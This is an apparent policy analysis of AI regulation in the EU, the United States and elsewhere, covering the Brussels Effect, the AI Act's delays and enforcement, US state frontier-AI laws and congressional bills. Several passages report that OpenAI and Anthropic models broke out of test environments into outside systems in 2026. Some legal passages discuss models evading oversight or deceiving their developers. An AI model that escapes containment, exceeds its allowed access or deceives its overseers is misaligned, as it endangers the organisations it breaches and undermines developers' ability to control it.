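The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses outright, such as systems that manipulate people. Its heaviest duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. These providers must document how the system works, control its risks, allow for human oversight and keep monitoring it after sale. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

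Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU AI Act would spread both through companies and through copying by governments. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to comply worldwide. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explained that the European market for AI products is large and that multinationals supply much of it. Alex Engler forecast a limited effect the same year in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. According to Crum, Engler expected companies to differ widely in how easily they could separate their European operations or push back against strict enforcement.

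Both forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT, when the draft law dealt mostly with high-risk uses. The EU has since postponed the duties for those uses, so the part of the forecast that Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about won't be properly tested until 2028 at the earliest.

Governments outside Europe have copied the EU's AI Act less than they copied its data protection rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had two AI laws resembling the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Some American states have passed laws that share some features with the Act. According to Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Congress would find it harder to copy the Act because several of its duties would conflict with the First Amendment's protection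 of free speech. American companies can still apply those duties voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

Crum gives a different reason to expect less copying. Privacy legislators could build on rights that most countries already recognised, but nobody yet knows which AI risks will matter or which remedies work, so many of the AI Act's provisions prescribe procedures and leave the details for later. Crum therefore expects governments to borrow parts of each other's rules, with the EU learning as much from other countries as they learn from it.

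### About 96 companies

The most quoted evidence for a Brussels Effect in AI comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari) reports the Foundation's figures for 2,973 companies, 13% of which said they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of that group, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU.

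| Group | Calculation | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | | 2,973 |
| Follow a formal AI framework | 13% of 2,973 | about 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% of 386 | about 205 |
| Cite it from outside the EU | 47% of 205 | about 96 |
| Cite it from the United States | 35% of 96 | about 34 |

The headline figure of "nearly half" therefore amounts to about 3% of the sample. The sample also favours large companies, which have more reason than small ones to think about European law. About 38 of the 600 North American companies (6%) cited the Act, compared with about 27 of the 1,279 Asian companies (2%) and at least 16% of EU companies. Information technology firms made up almost two fifths of the citing companies outside the EU. The foundation calls the effect significant but "not yet broad-based".

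Citing the Act also does not show that a company complies with it. For *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO had a language model read companies' annual reports, websites and policies, and record an answer only where the text clearly supported it. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the results, and companies could correct their entries. The data therefore cover only what companies publish. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four reported assessing whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Only 12.4% of the whole sample reported a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems.

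A company based outside the EU isn't necessarily following the EU AI Act by choice. The Act binds any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, as many large American technology companies do, although Hajdari's article opens by saying the foreign firms have no legal obligation to follow it. A bank in Ohio that applied the Act's hiring rules to applicants in Ohio would be good evidence of a Brussels Effect, but the data don't show whether any company does this.

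### Who signed the Code of Practice

The evidence is better for general-purpose models, because companies had to choose publicly whether to follow a voluntary code. Developers can follow the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

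Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code. The Commission's list names 21 that accepted all of it, plus xAI, which accepted only part. Comparing that list with the White House accord of September 2026 shows which companies are willing to accept commitments from each government.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | Whole code | Signed |
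| Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Whole code | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Chinese developers | None on the list | None |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the EU's AI Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI criticized the chapters it rejected for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Both companies must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way, with more paperwork and less certainty.

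Five of the largest American developers accepted the whole code while the US government opposed binding AI rules. They had a commercial reason, because the Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden. Developers test a model for safety before releasing it anywhere, so testing done for the EU also covers the model that Americans use. Such testing is the most plausible way the Act could protect people outside Europe.

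Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may have changed little, because the leading developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had promised to do so. The code lets a regulator enforce some of these practices, which will matter most when a developer would rather drop a test to keep up with a rival.

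### Products that Europe got late

Companies have also withheld AI products from Europe or changed them only there. Google opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator raised questions. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. It released the features there in the spring of 2025. Meta launched its personal agent Muse on 8 September 2026 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026) and brought it to the EU on 7 December (*Meet Muse*, 2026).

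Meta went further with its Llama models, which developers can download and adapt. From 2024 its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

Most of these cases were delays of a few months, and the companies that gave reasons blamed data protection or competition law more than the AI Act. They also had an interest in making European rules look burdensome, as Lancieri and colleagues suggested of Apple and Meta. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that American firms increasingly redesign their services only for Europe because they resent the rules.

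OpenAI used both methods in 2023. In March, Italy's data regulator stopped the company from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. When the service returned, Europeans had a new form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Around the same time, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training, though it may have been planning this anyway. The division still fits the GDPR evidence, since a form is easy to offer in one region, while a setting inside the product is simpler to offer to everyone.

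### The high-risk rules move to 2027 and 2028

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, days before they were due to start, through Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the changes.

| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
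| Chatbots must tell users that they are AI | August 2026 | No change |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

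The delay will reduce protection for longer than sixteen months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties will not apply to a system already on the market when they start unless its provider substantially changes it. Companies that launch hiring software before December 2027 can therefore keep selling it under the old conditions, and the delay gives them a reason to launch before then. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff in using AI and extended some relief for small businesses to companies with up to 750 employees.

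Other parts became stricter. Lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to let companies skip registering systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. They also gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### American pressure, late standards and European industry

American officials had asked for weaker rules. In April 2025, two months after Vance's speech in Paris, the administration wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice, Bloomberg reported. In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers to revisit their digital rules if they wanted lower steel tariffs. In December, after the EU had fined the social network X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton,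 a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's digital laws, from entering the United States.

American pressure does not explain the content of the amendment well. American developers are most exposed to the duties on general-purpose models, which the EU left unchanged. It relaxed the high-risk duties, which fall on a much wider group that includes European banks, manufacturers and employers. The Commission also proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick made his demand, although other Americans had complained earlier.

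Late technical standards better explain why lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties in particular. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for example, and companies need a standard for measuring accuracy. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline in 2025, so companies would have had to show compliance without an agreed test. The Commission's original proposal would have started the high-risk duties once standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers kept the dates but dropped the link to standards and guidance. Unlike the comparable clause in the bank rules, the AI amendment does not refer to what foreign countries are doing.

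Late standards don't fully explain the changes, though. The Commission could have issued interim guidance and started on time, and the relief for mid-sized companies had nothing to do with standards. European industry had lobbied hard, and in July 2025 more than 40 executives, including the heads of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, then proposed one four months later. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) describes the amendment as part of a wider programme to simplify EU law. One change exempted AI in factory machinery from most of the high-risk rules, which mainly helps an industry where Europe is strong.

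The missing standards probably made some delay unavoidable, and worries about European competitiveness explain much of the rest. In August 2025, Crum thought that American pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians had together pushed the Commission to consider a pause. American pressure may well have made a pause easier to accept, but it is hard to find a clause that resulted from it alone. Permissive American policy also had an indirect effect, because European firms feared falling behind American rivals that faced no such rules.

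This reading calls for caution because the duties on general-purpose models were already in force, and the bank capital rules suggest that governments find it easier to postpone a rule than to withdraw one. American pressure might have succeeded against those duties if it had come before they took effect.

### Enforcement begins

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider. Refusing to answer a request is also punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU after months of requests, before the Commission could compel it.

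The Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the responsible unit has 36 staff. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Of Bradford's conditions, regulatory capacity is the one the EU meets least convincingly for AI.

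The AI Office first targeted the companies whose models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. By mid-October it had sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

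Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had breached any organisations based in the EU.

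The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test and reaches real systems. One view is that it does, because the company never intended a real-world test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has a stronger argument if the company was already selling that model or a closely related one in Europe.

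The Commission has a mixed record under pressure, but it fined Google in July 2026 despite earlier American threats. An investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would go further, because the EU would be judging how American companies test products before release. Trump could call that extraterritorial, as he did the global minimum tax.

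## American state AI laws and the bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal safety law for frontier AI, but its developers still face binding state laws. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois each signed a safety law for the most advanced models. Legislators estimate that these states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so a developer could hardly stay out of all three.

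### Three laws from one template

The three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

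The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws comes from Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the research group Epoch AI counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But developers rarely publish how much computation they use in training, and the newest models probably exceed the threshold.

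A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release them. It must follow that framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed it | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
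| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Protects whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

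All three states shorten the reporting time to 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. New York added an office to oversee developers. Illinois added the audits and made large developers give staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. An auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, with sensitive parts removed.

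These laws may cover more of a developer's internal use of AI than the EU's AI Act does. The framework must cover models that a company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of SB 315, also requires large developers to send the state a summary of these internal risks, normally every three months.

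The duty to report incidents is much narrower. The same text lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not count unless a model had deceived its developer.

The state fines are also small. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, a first fine in Illinois would be at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. The developer may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the state fines.

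Tests done for these states, like those done for the EU, cover the model that everyone uses, so the laws are still likely to affect users in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. A developer also can't avoid the Illinois law by moving, because the law requires a filing from any large developer that offers its model in the state. A company can choose Texas company law by filing a form, but to avoid the Illinois law it would have to stop offering its model in Illinois.

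### Washington tries to stop the states

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress then left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill.

Trump responded in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and specify when states with such laws could lose federal broadband money. Two other agencies had to look for ways to override state rules, and Trump's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

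A president's order can't preempt a state law by itself, because it is neither an act of Congress nor a regulation that Congress authorised. Companies must obey the state law until someone persuades a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order relied partly on the argument that states may not unduly burden trade with other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule that barred the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. States can defend their AI laws on similar grounds, since those laws treat local and outside developers alike.

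GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) claims that the order succeeded in rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. It gives no evidence, and the dates only partly support the claim.

Trump's order does not explain why Texas narrowed its AI law. Legislators dropped most of an ambitious draft early in 2025, and the governor signed the narrower law in June, six months before the order.

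Colorado's law, which Trump's order criticised by name, required companies to take reasonable care that software for decisions such as hiring did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators to revise it when he signed it in 2024, and in August 2025 they postponed its start to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Legislators replaced it with a narrower law the next month. The lawsuit may have hurried them or led them to narrow the law further, but state officials had been looking for a way to soften it for two years.

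The best evidence for federal influence comes from Utah. Early in 2026 the White House told legislators that it opposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the bill failed. Utah's Republican legislature had more reason than California's to avoid a quarrel with Trump. Illinois, by contrast, finished its law half a year after the order. Federal pressure therefore seems to have worked mainly where state politicians were already sympathetic or had doubts.

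### A ratchet or a ceiling

California had first tried a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, which became the basis of SB 53. California State Assembly staff described SB 53 as "very light-touch". Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

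CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law and the strictest ones failed. It attributed the similarity between American and European rules mainly to shared origins, since many of the same companies and experts advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic. Companies' compliance with these rules everywhere is therefore weak evidence of a Brussels Effect.

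There is some evidence that state AI laws are getting stricter. So far each new law has been at least as strict as California's on most points, although New York's leaves out whistleblower protections. New York and Illinois give companies less time than California does to report incidents, and they fine repeat offenders more. Early versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after opposition from industry. Illinois kept it in its bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald.

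But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which suggests that it required little they weren't willing to do. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors check whether a company meets its own standards. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The fines may even discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above a fixed level on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and a rival promises only to take such tests into account. An auditor can easily tell if the first developer breaks its promise, and the state can then fine that developer, but the rival has promised so little that it can hardly be in breach.

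A defender of these laws would reply that legislators don't yet know how strict a standard to write into law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Published frameworks also let legislators see which company has the strictest practice, which they could later require of every company.

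The state laws probably raise the minimum for careless developers and make it harder for careful ones to cut back quietly. They have not yet pushed the leading companies beyond what those companies would accept, so until mid-2026 industry practice worked more like a ceiling on what the laws required. That ceiling was not fixed, since SB 1047 had passed California's legislature and failed because of one governor's veto. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to introduce a federal bill for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A few months earlier, CSIS had concluded that this idea had lost support.

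### A federal version of the state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made the three states' laws national and preempted state laws aimed specifically at AI development. The preemption clause had already caused Trahan trouble, according to Roll Call (2026).

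| | State laws | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine | $1 million to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per day |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | 15 days |
| Auditors | Illinois requires them and sets conditions | Federal officials license them |
| What auditors judge | Whether the company follows the law and its own framework | Also whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |

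Most of these figures come from *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The change in the last row would have been the largest, because developers could no longer have passed an audit just by keeping weak promises. A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million. But the draft would have given developers in New York and Illinois five times as long to report an incident, and it would have protected auditors from lawsuits over harm caused by models they had audited.

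Under the Great American AI Act, states could still have regulated how people use AI, and their attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. But states would have lost the power to make stricter rules for developers. California would have lost its law requiring summaries of training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

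Supporters wanted one standard because companies would otherwise face different audits, forms and regulators in each state. The three states already reduce this problem by letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. A federal law without such audits or a preemption clause would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place.

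Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. They had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

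House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Three bills and a new Congress

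By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
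|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

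The revised FRONTIER Act would change the American position least, but it would still replace unenforceable promises, such as those in the White House Accord, with law. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which the EU does not have for general-purpose models. Hashim and his colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That is partly right, since the government has pulled models from the market and asked for others to be held back, but licensing would come with published rules and apply to every developer.

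The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would cover a break-in like those of 2026. Officials could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. These limits would be a major change for a country that refused to sign a statement of principles in Paris. Foreign competitors wouldn't face them, so the administration's argument about China applies most strongly to this bill.

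Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026 and take control of Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democratic leaders will then decide which bills reach a vote, and getting a vote was the obstacle in the House in September. A law that preempts state rules and puts little in their place looks less likely now, though Republican senators had already rejected one almost unanimously.

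Passing a strict law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republicans. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not joined the new version of the FRONTIER Act. Trump might accept something close to the accord, but he has shown no sign of wanting a licensing system.

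Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would have to meet most of its requirements from December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. The audits in Illinois begin earlier, in January 2028.

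## How other governments and AI companies responded

Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all planned in 2024 to bind AI developers by law, but only South Korea did so. Japan and Canada had begun to back away from their plans before President Trump took office, so a race to the bottom set off by his policies does not fully explain the pattern. China and India added binding rules while the United States was removing them.

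| Country | Plan in 2024 | What followed | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A general AI law | In force since January 2026, but no fines for at least a year | Companies need time to prepare |
| Japan | Ruling-party proposal to bind the largest developers | AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no fines | Japan uses and invests in AI too little |
| United Kingdom | A law for the most powerful models | No AI law yet | International agreement should come first |
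| Canada | A law for high-impact systems, already before Parliament | The bill lapsed in January 2025 | Policy should stress economic benefits |
| India | Government permission for untested models, an idea it dropped within weeks | Voluntary guidelines, plus compulsory labels on AI-made content since February 2026 | Existing laws cover most harms |
| China | A general AI law | No general law, but more binding rules on particular uses | Rules must balance development with security |

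### Five governments outside China

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers companies that offer AI for sensitive purposes such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the American state laws, must also assess risks throughout a model's life and monitor for accidents. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. But the highest fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, so the law will have little force even after the grace period ends.

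In Japan, a team from the ruling party proposed duties and penalties for the largest developers in February 2024. By December, a government expert panel had recommended relying mostly on existing laws. The act that followed lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but not punish them. The panel knew by then that Trump had won the election and had promised to cancel Biden's order, though Japan had long preferred voluntary guidelines.

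Canada's bill lapsed because Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament two weeks before Trump's inauguration. The next government chose not to revive it in 2025, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. American pressure could have influenced that choice, since Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

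The evidence of American influence is strongest for Britain. In July 2024 its new government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The following February, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly for fear of driving AI companies away. Britain still intends to seek international agreement before it passes an AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States opposes such an agreement.

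India had few AI rules to loosen. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable models, then dropped the requirement the same month after start-ups complained. In its November 2025 guidelines, it concluded that India did not need a separate AI law. But three months later it ordered online platforms to label AI-made images, audio and video.

China and South Korea also require labels on AI-made content, and the EU kept its rule on machine-readable marks in the 2026 amendment. Fake videos harm a government's own voters, and labels cost companies little. Governments delayed or softened the rules on dangerous capabilities, which cost developers more and protect foreigners as much as citizens.

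### China's strict services and open models

China had planned a general AI law, but its cabinet left the draft off its 2025 legislative plan. China has kept adding narrower rules to the filing system for public AI services. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 covers AI safety.

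Chinese companies also release many of their best models for anyone to download. A hospital in Brazil can run one of these models on its own computers without being subject to China's filing rules, and can retrain it to remove any limits the developer built in. China's strict rules for its own public therefore do little to restrict how people elsewhere use its models.

China also uses the open models in its diplomacy. At a UN meeting in July 2026, it presented them as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Many governments want cheap AI they can control more than they want safety rules, but no regulator can recall copies of a model once it is released.

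### Forums without enforcement

The United States has stayed in most international discussions of AI, but none of the bodies below can order a developer to do anything.

| Body | American role | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Takes part; refused the Paris statement, endorsed the Delhi one | Nothing; countries make voluntary declarations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member | Nothing; members test models together |
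| UN scientific panel | Voted against its membership | Nothing; it writes reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | Took part in July 2026 | Nothing; it is a discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | No power to inspect developers |
| American–Chinese AI dialogue | One of two members | Possibly warnings of serious incidents, on terms not yet public |
| Manchester Compact | Belongs to the G20, where Britain will propose it | No agreed text yet |

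The international AI summits have moved away from safety. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to test for dangerous abilities. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, they made promises about data on how people use AI and about testing in more languages. The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier, endorsed the India declaration along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. But the declaration was voluntary, and the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

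The American delegation went to Delhi largely to sell American AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI, volunteers to help them use it, and a plan to include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages.

The network of AI safety institutes, in which government testing bodies compare methods, began in November 2024 with the United States as chair. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Six months later the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. All three bodies dropped "safety" from their names, but the joint tests continued.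 These tests are a step towards agreed technical rules like those port inspectors already had in 1982.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. When it voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. At the dialogue's first meeting in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. The international law professor Magliveras (2026) concludes that neither the panel nor the dialogue can lead to binding law.

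One binding treaty on AI does exist. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under President Biden. Magliveras notes that by August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified it. Even if they had, the convention would have done little about frontier AI, because it mainly protects human rights and lets each government decide how.

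### Rival blocs

China created its own organisation in July 2026, when 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). At least five more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

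According to Magliveras, the WAICO treaty covers only civilian AI. Every member sits on the organization's council, which decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. WAICO's tasks are to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, align technical standards and share good practice. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Any state may join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

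WAICO could become important even without the power to inspect developers. If its members adopted common technical standards based on Chinese practice, companies selling to them would have a reason to follow those standards, as foreign companies do in Europe. Magliveras also thinks it could eventually adopt legally binding principles, and its work could then shape what the UN does. But its members want access to AI at least as much as limits on it, so it is unlikely to start with strict rules for developers.

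The United States has organised a bloc around permissive rules. The bloc, Pax Silica, began as an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. Its members include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In June 2026, 35 countries signed an American statement under the initiative. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

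The statement is worded loosely enough that a signatory could keep a strict law and say that it encourages investment by building trust. Access to American chips and models gives countries a stronger reason than the statement does to stay on good terms with the United States.

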